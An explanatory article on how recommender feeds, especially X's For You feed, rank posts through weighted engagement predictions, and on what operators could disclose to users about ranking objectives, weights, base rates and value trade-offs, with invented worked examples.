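# What recommender systems should tell users about their goals and trade-offs

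## How a feed is ranked and the ways users can be told about it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger pool. Social media feeds, video and music services, online shops, news apps and job sites all use one. Users usually don't type a search query, because the posts, films or vacancies are already in order when they open the app. That order has a large effect on what people pay attention to. *The Soap Box as a Black Box* (Leerssen, 2020) cites YouTube's figure that 70% of its viewing comes through recommendations.

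The operator of a feed builds its ranking to maximize a quantity called the ranking objective. What the operator cares about, such as whether people find the service worth returning to, is hard to measure directly, so engineers substitute a proxy they can count, such as clicks, replies or minutes watched. Users see the resulting list but not the objective, and they cannot work out the objective from the list because many different objectives could have produced it.

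### One feed request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its For You feed is the easiest to examine. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the version that X released in September 2025. The post is a reply by an account with the paid blue checkmark, scored for a viewer who does not follow that account. X has since published a rewritten system that follows the same broad sequence but uses different numbers.

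The software starts by gathering about 1,700 candidate posts, many of them from accounts the viewer follows. The reply comes through a separate component that merges posts by strangers from about 35 sources. Staff set which sources run and how many posts each one contributes, while the models that match strangers' posts to a viewer's interests learn from past behaviour. Fixed rules, which engineers coded by hand, then drop any post that is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or one the viewer has already seen.

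Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this viewer is to react to the post in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying or reposting. These estimates are the predicted engagement. People at X chose which reactions to predict, but the model derived from data the probability of each one, for instance a 3% chance that this viewer replies.

The system then combines the predictions into one score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write this score as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where p is the predicted probability of each reaction and w is its weight. The weights that X published in August 2026 include 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, according to the blog walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B has 4% and 3%. A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10, and B scores 0.5 × 0.04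 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17, so B ranks higher. If X gave replies the same 0.5 weight as likes, A would rank higher, with 0.055 to B's 0.035, even though the predictions hadn't changed. Li and Gao distinguish estimating how people will react, which is forecasting, from setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform.

Two multipliers of 0.75 then reduce the traced reply to 0.5625 of its score, one because the viewer does not follow the author and the other because the post is a reply. These values are defaults in the code, which X can override in the running system. Visibility filters then remove or demote items regardless of their ranking score. Four of these filters, if X has switched them on, drop posts that Grok, the company's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The filters combine human and learned decisions. Engineers wrote the rule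 that removes spam, but a model labels which posts are spam, and Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of the label in the release.

Last, the software mixes the remaining posts with advertisements, account suggestions and other modules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that in the 2026 version this step can also reorder the ranked posts so that ads appear only beside compatible content. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that many services choose content and ads with separate recommenders that have different objectives, so a true statement about the posts may not cover the ads between them.

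Users also affect the ranking, because they upload the posts and their clicks feed back into the predictions. An operator can therefore know its own weights exactly and still not know which posts those weights will move up the feed next month.

### Explaining one item and disclosing the system

Most explanations of recommendations are item explanations, which explain why a particular person was shown a particular item, such as "Because you watched a film about volcanoes". A system disclosure describes how the ranking works for all items and users. Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, call these local and global explanations, and note that research has concentrated heavily on the local kind.

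Suppose a video service has 200 films about volcanoes, and a viewer who has watched one of them gets all the others as candidates for recommendation. The service ranks the candidates by predicted minutes watched, and a three-hour compilation of eruptions comes first. The label "Because you watched a film about volcanoes" is true, since the compilation would not have appeared without that earlier viewing. It explains why the viewer sees a film about volcanoes, but not why the service chose this one. The label would be just as true if the service ranked the films by ratings, by how much viewers reported learning, or by advertising revenue, though it might then appear on a different film.

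Some item explanations do not describe how the system chose the item. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, distinguish explanations, which honestly describe the mechanism, from justifications, which give plausible reasons that may be unrelated to it. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, describe how a shop can produce a justification by finding "Customers who bought…" patterns in its sales data and attaching a matching pattern to an item that a different method selected. The resulting statement about customers is accurate, but it is not the reason the item was recommended.

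The way researchers use the word "transparency" blurs this further. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that the standard definition of transparency is to "explain how the system works", yet studies often measure it by asking whether users understand why they got a particular recommendation. A service could score well on that question just by explaining individual recommendations, without saying what its ranking maximises.

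### Seven aims that can conflict

Transparency is only one of the things an explanation can be for. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims, and researchers still work from that list:

- effectiveness: helping people make good decisions
- efficiency: helping them decide faster
- persuasiveness: convincing them to try or buy
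- satisfaction: making the system easier or more enjoyable to use
- trust: raising their confidence in the system
- transparency: explaining how the system works
- scrutability: letting them tell the system it is wrong

These aims can conflict. In Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments with films and cameras, tailoring the explanation to the user made it less effective, though it may have raised satisfaction. Gedikli and others tested for such conflicts in a laboratory study, which Jannach and colleagues recount. The 105 participants rated films from an explanation alone, then unknowingly rated the same films again with full details and a trailer. A small gap between the two ratings means the explanation helped people judge the film, while a higher first rating means it led them to overrate it. Clouds of descriptive keywords left almost no gap but took significantly longer to use. A bare count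 of how many people had given the film four stars or more caused the most overrating.

Balog and Radlinski measured all seven aims together. They had 702 crowd workers recommend films to strangers and write a reason, each time with instructions to serve one aim, and 107 recipients then rated the best of these texts. Ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were closely correlated, while transparency and scrutability were less correlated with the rest. The most useful result for disclosure concerns the comparison text, a neutral synopsis that gave no reason for the choice. It scored 3.24 out of 4 on trust, just below the best score of 3.25, but had the lowest transparency score, 2.76. Those figures come from only 29 observations, and the transparency gap mostly vanished when recipients saw three films at a time, so the result needs some caution. Still,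 an operator that tests its explanations only for trust or satisfaction would have little reason to replace a text that explains nothing. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) also cites findings that users can feel a sense of transparency merely from knowing that explanations are available.

Telling users the ranking objective mainly serves transparency, and also scrutability if they can act on it. It may not make recommendations more persuasive, and could make them less so, which gives a seller reason to prefer explanations such as "Because you watched".

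### Where users meet disclosures

Operators give information about ranking in several places. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, requires a formal description in the terms of service. Users can open a "Why am I seeing this?" panel from a menu beside a post or an advertisement, and labels such as "Sponsored" appear on the item itself. Settings pages offer lists of interests and switches. Transparency pages on company websites describe the system in more detail, and X also publishes code.

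In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a taxonomy of the cues that users can reach from an app. They define a cue as an interface element that refers to a ranking, advertising or moderation decision and offers a reason or source, a path to more information, or a way to act on the decision. They classify each cue along three dimensions. Design form covers where the cue sits and how many actions it takes to reach. Information content covers which decision the cue concerns, how specific it is, and whether the user can trace it to a record. User agency covers what the user can do in response, from hiding a post to filing an appeal. They then recorded 210 cues in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn.

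| Decision the cue concerns | Cues | Visible where the decision appears | Links to a history, log or repository | Offers a way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and integrity | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Ranking has the most cues, but they are the weakest. Users typically needed two actions to reach a menu or information panel, four to reach a settings page and five to reach a documentation page. Guo and Wei call this pattern "compliance by displacement", meaning that the information exists but is far from the moment when the ranking affects the user. Many cues let people hide a post or ask for less of something, but only 9% of all cues explained how widely an action would apply or how long its effect would last.

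The counts may differ for other regions, devices and accounts, and the study did not test whether any cue was true. Ad cues do better than ranking cues partly because platforms already have systems and public archives for ad disclosure. This suggests that at least some of the gap comes from what platforms have chosen to build.

### Who needs to know what

Leerssen sorts European disclosure rules by audience. Users get notices and explanations so that they can make choices. Public authorities get audits and reports so that they can hold platforms to public standards such as non-discrimination. Academics and civil society groups get data that they can study without applying a fixed standard, and they may find problems that the rules don't cover.

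A user only has to decide whether to stay, whether to change a setting or switch feeds, and how far to treat a high position in the feed as a sign of quality or importance. For these decisions, a plain sentence about the feed's goal and its main trade-offs is more useful than a table of thirty weights. Leerssen doubts that even good notices achieve much, because most people ignore them and those who read them may have no comparable platform to move to. This is a strong reason not to rely on user notices alone, but a weaker reason to withhold them, because a public statement also commits the operator to something that others can check.

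Checking what a recommender system does requires different information. Each person sees only their own feed and cannot tell from it what the system does across a population, so an auditor needs the settings in actual use and a record of what the system recommended to many people. For such reasons, *Seeing what others are seeing* (2023), Leerssen's later thesis, argues that the law should put less weight on explaining algorithms and more on making a platform's behaviour observable. Some details, such as the list of keywords that trigger demotion, are suitable only for auditors, because publishing them would help spammers avoid demotion.

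Creators fall between these groups. They use the platform, but they want to know why an item did or did not gain exposure, meaning the share of attention that the ranking gives it. Varasteh and Burke trained a second, easier-to-interpret model to predict exposure from features such as an item's popularity. It accounted for 83 to 93% of the variation in exposure across three recommenders and two datasets, one of films and one of music. On the music data, a single feature accounted for 60 to 70%, and for two of the three recommenders that feature was popularity. Several of the other features are harder to interpret because the method computes them only from users who received the item and sets them to zero when nobody did, so they already contain some information about exposure. Varasteh and Burke defend this as suited to describing exposure after the fact. A musician could still learn from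 the popularity result that low exposure need not mean listeners disliked the song.

Stray and colleagues also count non-users among the people with a stake in a recommender. A feed can affect the job or local politics of someone who never opens the app, and a panel inside the app will not reach that person.

### What a full disclosure could contain

Mozilla's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* asks companies to publish the technical design of their systems, the inputs, and the rules and policies that affect recommendations, as completely as possible rather than through select examples. It also criticises how little outsiders know about what the models in these systems optimise for. Disclosure to users should therefore naturally start with the ranking objective, in plain words, and the proxies that stand in for it. It should also cover the value trade-offs, where an operator accepts less of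 one good for more of another, such as less watch time for more diversity. Users learn little from a stated goal unless they also know what the operator gives up for it, because almost any operator can truthfully claim to value diversity to some degree.

A disclosure could also name the decision-makers. Users have no way to tell whether an engineer, an executive, an advertiser or a legislator chose the weights in a score, the discount on strangers' posts or the meaning of "spam" in a language model's instructions. The disclosure could also describe the ranking's effects beyond the individual user, on public discourse, the exposure of marginalised groups, energy use and the people who work for or through the platform.

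Each of these statements needs to include the date when it was accurate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned in 2023 that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already updated the published file once. The weight on a reply was 13.5 at the time. Li and Gao report that X had cut it to 5 by August 2026, so anyone still using the 2023 table would overstate it almost threefold.

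## Stating what the ranking is built to maximise

An operator can describe its ranking objective by its purpose ("We show you posts that are relevant to you"), its proxies ("We look at likes, replies and reports") or its weights ("a reply has ten times the weight of a like"). All three descriptions can be true of the same feed, and a user who has read only one can easily form a wrong idea of the others. X published versions of all three during 2026, so its feed is a good case for studying what users learn from each.

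### From purpose to weights

Elon Musk's AI company xAI publishes X's ranking code. The introduction to that code, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), explains that the model uses a person's past likes, replies and shares to work out what is relevant to them. X therefore presents relevance as the feed's purpose. But the same document calls the ranking formula's output a "relevance score". If "relevant" just means "high-scoring", the feed cannot fail to show relevant posts, and users learn nothing from the claim. A purpose is checkable only if the operator defines it separately from the score. For example, the operator could define it as showing posts that viewers would later call worth their time, and then ask viewers whether they were.

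The proxies are more informative. xAI lists 15 reactions that the model predicts. Eleven count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, pausing on the post and following the author. The other four count against it: marking it "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. A user can see from this list that the feed is ranked on expected behaviour, and that the list has no entry for whether the viewer learned something or was glad to have seen the post.

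The list does not show how much each entry matters, and some entries do not matter at all. When X published its weights in August, the weight on a profile click was zero. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the weight on the yes-or-no prediction that a viewer will dwell was also zero, although each predicted second of dwelling added 0.004. Someone who had read the list in May would reasonably have thought that profile visits helped a post. The list was also incomplete. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the same release.

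The ranking multiplies each proxy pₖ by a weight wₖ and adds the results to get a single score, S = Σ wₖpₖ. If replies have a weight of 5 and likes a weight of 0.5, raising the predicted probability of a reply by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising the predicted probability of a like by ten. Users couldn't learn this from a statement of purpose or a list of proxies.

Weights do not show how the model arrives at its probabilities. Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher in Hamburg, made this criticism in January in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He argued that a bias towards populist and far-right content no longer needs to appear in the code, because a model trained on people's reactions learns by itself that insults and emotional posts get more reactions. This was expert comment, without measurements, but the general point seems right. Two feeds with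 identical weights can behave very differently if their models learned from different audiences. A table of weights also leaves out any adjustments made to the score after the sum, such as a discount on strangers' posts or a boost for paying accounts.

In X's introduction, xAI writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is an input to the model, and the claim may well be true of the inputs, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim that no person decides what the feed rewards. Machine Learning At Scale reports that its writer, who reads such code professionally, had assumed the weighted sum with engineer-tuned weights was gone, then found it still in use in the May code.

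### What X released in 2026

PPC Land (2026) reported that X published its new ranking code on 20 January, ten days after Musk promised to publish all of it and to repeat this every four weeks. The release showed the structure of the system, but X withheld the weights, citing security. The second release, on 15 May, added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run, a small pre-trained model and the code that places ads. It gave the formula, but again without the weights.

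People filled the gap with guesses and old figures. A guide called *X Algorithm Playbook* estimated that a block cancels out 10 likes and a report cancels out 20. On the day of the January release, the news site PiunikaWeb (2026) said that a reply the author engages with is worth roughly 150 likes. That ratio comes from weights Twitter published in 2023, which were 75 for such a reply and 0.5 for a like. The article also repeated a user's claim that bookmarks act as huge multipliers.

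X published the weights with the third release, on 13 August. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, X said it wanted people "to be able to answer for themselves" whether the platform limits their reach and why they see particular content. The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied the full table from the repository and cited the line of the file that contains the largest positive weight. Its numbers match those Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian security site, in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and the rounded figures in Social Media Today.

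X has since changed some of the values. Mick, a creator, tracks them from release to release in a December thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

| Predicted reaction | Weight, 13 August | Weight, early December |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing by copied link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply | 5 | not given |
| Sharing by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | not given |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
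| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Bookmarks, the supposed multiplier, had a weight of zero in December.

The published numbers also help users interpret X's announcements. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that X would stop relying primarily on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. By December the weight on a like had risen by about 40%. A user who heard only the announcement might therefore have guessed wrongly about likes. The announcement could still be accurate, because X may have changed the predictions or the choice of candidates instead.

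### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

X's ranking formula multiplies its weights by the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, and does not count the likes and reports the post has already received. X explained this in a comment added to the code on 14 August, after people had begun to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes. They got that figure by dividing the weight on reports, 234, by the weight on likes, 0.5. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, had warned followers on the day of the August release that a single report can destroy an entire post. As Antipov relays X's comment, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the weight on reports has to be large for them to affect the score at all.

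The report weight is 468 times the like weight, but if reports are over 1,000 times rarer than likes, predicted reports subtract less than 47% of what predicted likes add to the score, on average. According to X's comment, the weights reflect both how much it values a reaction and how often people take it. A user who sees only the weight can't separate these two factors. The same problem affects the popular claim that a copied link is worth 40 likes. If people copy links 40 times less often than they like posts, the two reactions contribute equally to the average score.

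The weight given to a reaction is likely to mislead users if they don't also know the reaction's base rate, meaning how often it happens on average. An operator that publishes weights could print the base rate next to each one, or multiply the two and publish the average contribution. This average is still imperfect, because a reaction that is equally likely for every candidate post adds the same amount to all of them and leaves their order unchanged. A better measure, though more work to produce, would be how many of the top ten posts in a typical feed would change if the operator set that weight to zero.

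The misreading could also have done some harm by giving anyone who believed it a reason to organise mass reporting. X wrote that a negative reaction mainly affects what it recommends to people who behave similarly, and that a report matters for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. A group that opens a post from a chat link and reports it together should therefore have much less effect on ranking. Social Media Today made the opposite mistake by telling brands that the penalties apply only to the viewer concerned, when reports can also influence what similar users see. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports might still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

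People also read the earlier weights as counts. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the 2023 code, equates one reply that the author engages with to 150 likes. The 2023 weight on a report was −369, according to the software vendor PostEverywhere, so the same arithmetic would have given a figure of 738 likes. People were still misreading the weights after three years of public numbers, which suggests that the numbers need to be published with an explanation from the start.

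### How one weight can reverse the order

We can extend the earlier two-post example to include copied links and reports. The probabilities are again invented, and the weights are from August. Post A is pleasant and gets likes, while post B is more contentious and gets replies.

| Reaction | Weight | Probability for A | Adds to A | Probability for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
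| Reply | 5 | 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.005 | 0.0250 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| Score | | | 0.0427 | | 0.0383 |

A ranks first. With the 2023 reply weight of 13.5 and everything else unchanged, B, the contentious post, would rank above A, scoring 0.0808 to A's 0.0597. The order flips at a reply weight of about 6.5. A purpose statement such as "we show you relevant posts" would be equally true of both rankings.

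Copying the link has the largest positive weight in the table but does not affect the order, because its probability is the same for both posts. The report term determines the order, even though the viewer has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of reporting B. Without that term, B would score higher, by 0.050 to 0.045. A correction of the 468-likes story should not suggest that reports are unimportant.

The statement "A reply has a weight of 5" is also incomplete. When the viewer and the author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, bringing it to 20. If two friends of the viewer had written A and B, A would score 0.0727 and B 0.1133. The same two posts can therefore appear in the opposite order when strangers wrote them.

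### What people say they value and what the feed amplifies

If a ranking is meant to maximise relevance but uses reactions as a proxy, it matters how much the two differ. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested this on X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship. Each participant completed a standard psychological survey covering 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. They also installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared the scores with each person's survey answers.

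Posts from followed accounts matched people's stated values, but the values in the posts the ranking was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with those the user had stated. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that the mismatch was clearest in replies, because people often reply to posts they dislike. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but the ranking seemed to learn more from them than from more common reactions. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, and Epstein said he did not yet know why.

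Stanford HAI's own summary of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes somewhat further, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That seems too broad if the mismatch is mainly in replies. The study was also observational, so it can't establish that the weight on replies caused the mismatch, and its feeds date from more than a year before the system X released in 2026.

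The standard is also open to doubt, because a person who values tradition may still want to read people who don't. Epstein himself called feeds that only echo a user's values "a very scary and dark reality". But a negative correlation is harder to explain this way than a weak one would be, since few people would ask for a feed that systematically favours what they care about less.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a broadly similar result from a separate experiment. Participants chose the values they wanted, and a language model scored each post in their feed for those values. The resulting order was uncorrelated with that of the existing engagement-based feed. The two studies' findings seem to conflict on which values engagement favours. The experiment found mostly individualistic ones, while Epstein's team reported in an article for Stuff that X is most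 likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. The studies measured different things, since the experiment added up the values in the whole feed and Epstein's team looked at which posts the ranking favoured. Until someone reconciles the findings, an operator should be careful about claiming that its feed promotes any particular value.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded to the Stanford study in August. Bier confirmed that X had once favoured replies, called the reply predictor the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and said X had known that angry replies were having this effect. Bier also said that X fixed the problem in July by giving the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

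Outsiders can check part of this against the published weights. If Bier meant the bonus for mutual follows, the code adds 15 to a base of 5, which makes the reply weight four times as large, not fifteen times. The bonus leaves the weight on replies to strangers' posts unchanged and works by moving friends' posts ahead of them. Bier gave no data for the reduction in ragebait, so outsiders can't check that claim. The exchange is still a fairly good argument for publishing weights, because without them nobody could have corrected even the fifteenfold figure.

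### Whether publishing weights invites gaming

The usual objection is that people will use the numbers to push their own posts. This worry is reasonable, and the advice given in the months after August partly supports it. Malk told creators in a thread that those still optimising for likes are "invisible". Social Media Today advised brands to maximise reach by getting people to re-share posts, and Foreground Digital's advice was "Make posts people forward". By the end of the month, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, was recommending native video and "reply loops" to musicians.

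X appears to have reacted. On 19 November it added labels, initially switched off, for posts that push people to reply, share or click. In early December it began checking the top 200 candidate posts for these labels each time it builds a feed. By X's own description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick also found a check named "copy link bait" in the code, but could not confirm that the penalties were live because the last switch is not public. Foreground Digital had told readers in August that nobody can beg for a copied link, but the check implies that people had started to or that X expected them to.

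The evidence consists of advice and a countermeasure, so it doesn't show how much gaming took place. Nobody has published a count of bait posts before and after the release, and people were writing posts to attract replies long before 2026.

Withholding the weights didn't prevent gaming advice either. Advisers relied on three-year-old numbers and guesses instead, and creators who followed them would have wasted effort on bookmarks. Large marketing firms can afford to experiment until they find out what works, so secrecy probably hurts small accounts more. Some of the behaviour that publication encourages is also harmless. A musician who writes posts that people want to send to a friend is doing roughly what X hopes for. If creators can raise a score in ways that make the feed worse, the score was already a poor proxy, and publication exposes the flaw sooner. But an operator may need months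 to fix it, and users have to live with the result in the meantime.

A compromise that published the order of importance but withheld the exact numbers would do little to prevent gaming. The advice to creators after August relied almost entirely on the order, with copied links first and likes near the bottom, and would have been the same without the numbers. The numbers matter more to researchers who want to check claims like Bier's. Secrecy is more useful for the details that separate permitted from forbidden behaviour. X withheld several cut-offs for how severe a violation must be, as well as the instructions it gives to Grok, its language model. A spammer could use these details to stay just below the limit, and ordinary users don't need them.

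### Whether it gives away trade secrets

Companies also argue that the ranking formula is valuable property that competitors could copy. X's conduct is evidence against the strong form of this argument, because it released its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone, including rivals, to reuse it. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told reporters that X wanted people to audit and criticise the code. A commenter on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) argued that the user base is the real asset and that a copy of the code is worthless without X's users and their posts. The commenter meant this as a criticism of X's openness, but it also implies that X gave away little.

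The weights in particular would not transfer well to a rival. X set them partly to offset how rarely its users take each action, so a company with different users and a different prediction model would have to find its own weights. The trained model that serves the live feed and the behavioural data behind it are probably worth much more, and X has not released either.

X is only one company, and its owner had publicly promised openness. A service that competes mainly on the quality of its recommendations might lose more by publishing its code. That is a reason to protect models and data, and perhaps exact weights. But a competitor would probably gain nothing from a sentence telling users that the feed favours posts they are likely to reply to.

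### A statement for users

A plain-language statement can cover all three levels in a few sentences, provided that it names the gap between the purpose and the proxies and explains the weights as predictions. It should also describe the feed as a whole. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished clearly between posts that draw engagement and posts they thought a feed should prioritise, and they judged the balance of the whole feed instead of rating posts one by one. For X's feed as the company released it in August, the statement could read:

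> We rank posts by how likely we think you are to react to them, because we want to show you relevant posts and can't measure relevance directly. A post moves up if we expect you to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link or follow its author. We give replies and copied links more weight than likes, partly because they are rarer. A post moves down if we expect you to report it, mark it "not interested", or mute or block its author. These are predictions about you, so a report from someone else does not cancel a fixed number of likes. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one, so you may see more posts that provoke you than you would choose. This describes the For You feed on 13 August 2026.

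## Showing what is given up for what

X's published weights balance different forms of engagement against each other. Most operators also have other goals, such as profit, variety or reliable information. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) surveys how researchers combine competing goals, and notes that goals do not always compete. For instance, making a playlist more musically coherent sometimes also made predictions more accurate. An operator should therefore measure whether pursuing one goal harms another before telling users that it does.

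### Three ways to combine goals

The simplest method is a weighted sum. Montagna's *Integration of Explainability in Recommender Systems to Enhance Enterprise Value Strategies* gives a common version for shops: (1 − α) × predicted interest + α × profit. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the shop from ranking purely by predicted interest to ranking purely by profit.

A shop using α = 0.2 might tell customers that profit counts for 20% of the ranking. This would mean little, because interest and profit have different units. Suppose product A has a predicted rating of 4.5 stars and earns the shop €1, while product B has 3.5 stars and earns €3. A scores 3.8 and B scores 3.4, so A ranks first. If an engineer enters the same profits in cents, A scores 23.6 and B scores 62.8, so B ranks first, and the shop can still say that profit counts for 20%. Customers would need to know how much more the shop earns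 from the list than it would at α = 0, and how much worse the products fit what customers want.

An operator can also put a hard limit on one goal and maximise another within it. Jannach describes a job site that has to show each paid vacancy to a minimum number of suitable people, and a hotel site that gives every property enough exposure to keep its owner from leaving. A hard limit doesn't set a fixed rate for trading one goal against the other. It has no effect on the other goal while the system meets it easily, but otherwise the system gives up as much of that goal as necessary. Users would need to know what the limit is, whom it protects, how often it changes their list and how much of the other goal is lost when it does. A job seeker who knows that the site owes some advertisers views will interpret a high position differently, but can't tell which vacancies are affected unless they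 are labelled.

In the third method, reordering, the system ranks items for one goal and then rearranges the result for another, for example by moving down the third post in a row from the same author. Jannach considers this probably the most common approach. Because the ranking score no longer determines the final order, the operator would have to tell users what the later step moves, how far, and how many items it can choose from. If that step receives only the top 50, it can't move up a good item ranked 51st, even if the operator says it values quality.

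Real systems mix these methods. Montagna classes the shop formula as a reordering method because it adjusts an existing recommender's scores. Other systems train the model on several goals at once, so the operator has no separate step to describe and can only report the model's output.

### A worked exchange rate

In this invented example, a feed ranks posts by the score engagement + k × quality. Engagement is an index set to 100 for a feed that ignores quality, and quality is the percentage of shown posts that reviewers rate as high quality. The operator has tested four values of k.

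| k | Engagement | High-quality posts | Engagement given up per extra point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | – |
| 0.25 | 99 | 28% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 36% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 90 | 44% | 0.75 |

The first eight-point gain in quality lowers engagement by one point, the next eight-point gain lowers it by three, and the last lowers it by six. The losses grow because the system starts with the swaps that reduce engagement least, replacing posts that were only slightly more engaging than a higher-quality alternative.

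None of the four settings beats another on both goals. Economists call such a set the Pareto frontier, meaning the settings at which no goal can rise without another falling. Suppose the operator ran the feed at a fifth setting, with engagement of 95 and quality of 30%. Setting k = 0.5 does better on both, so the operator would have given up more engagement than it needed to for that level of quality. It could still truthfully say that it had given up five points of engagement for the sake of quality, and users could only spot the unnecessary loss if the operator showed them the alternatives.

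A system can also leave the frontier by pushing one goal too hard. Montagna recounts simulations of a shop whose recommendations favour profitable products. Up to a threshold, the shop earns more and its recommendations stay relevant. Beyond it, customers become much less likely to buy, and earnings fall too.

In the example, k limits how much engagement the system will give up for each point of quality. At k = 0.5, it takes the step that loses 0.375 points of engagement per point of quality and refuses the one that loses 0.75. The resulting setting scores 96 + 0.5 × 36 = 114, compared with 113 for the setting above it in the table and 112 for the one below.

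This only works because k multiplies quality in the same units that the table reports. If an engineer records quality as a fraction between 0 and 1 instead of a percentage, the operator needs k = 50 to get the same feed. In a real system, k usually multiplies a model's score for each post, while users care about the mix of posts in the whole feed. Nobody can calculate how k will change that mix without running the feed and measuring it.

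Even with the right units, an operator could choose a flattering figure. At k = 0.5, it has given up 4 points of engagement for 16 points of quality, an average of 0.25 each. It could also truthfully quote 0.375, the price of the last step, or 0.5, the most it was willing to pay. Reporting the outcomes avoids this problem. For the feed in the example, a disclosure could read:

> Our reviewers rate 36% of the posts in this feed as high quality. If we ranked only for engagement, that share would be 20%, and people would react to posts about 4% more. We tested a setting that reached 44% but decided against it because reactions would have fallen by about another 6%.

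The last two sentences matter most, because users learn from them what the operator could have done but chose not to. Many operators should already have such figures, since companies routinely test ranking changes on some of their users before adopting them.

The figures should also include the time period they cover. Jannach points out that clickbait headlines raise clicks in the short term but can leave readers disappointed and less trusting later. A two-week test could therefore overstate how much is lost by favoring quality. Suppliers may also respond to the setting. Montagna cites a theoretical study by Zhou and Zou in which a profit-based recommender leads sellers to raise their prices to compete for recommendations, which lowers overall profit. This effect would probably not show up in a test on a small group of customers for a few weeks.

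The choice of method also affects which alternatives the operator sees. Suppose the feed could also reach engagement of 93 with quality of 39%. No tested setting beats this on both goals, so it belongs on the frontier. But it scores higher than the 96/36 setting only if k is above 1, and higher than the 90/44 setting only if k is below 0.6. No value of k satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum will never select it. The operator could still find it by maximizing engagement among settings with at least 38% quality.

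Hard limits and weighted sums also behave differently over time. Today, requiring quality to be at least 36% would produce the same feed as setting k = 0.5. On a day with few good posts, the weighted sum would let quality fall, while the hard limit would keep quality at 36% and let engagement fall as far as necessary. A user who knew only today's outcomes could not tell which of these would happen.

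### What a word like "healthy" stands for

These figures are only informative if users know what the operator counts as quality. Karpati, Najjar and Ambrossio (2020), in *Ethics of Food Recommender Applications*, worked on this problem for apps that steer shoppers towards "healthy" or "green" products. They observe that finding the cheapest kilogram of bread within half a mile is straightforward, while finding the healthiest is not, because the app's makers have to decide what "healthy" means. They propose that an app start from the word it uses and then answer a chain of questions:

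1. What criteria must a product meet to count as healthy?
2. Who says these criteria are necessary and sufficient?
3. Why should users trust them on this?
4. What other goals affect the recommendation, what are they for, and what are their consequences for the user?
5. How does the app balance those goals against health?

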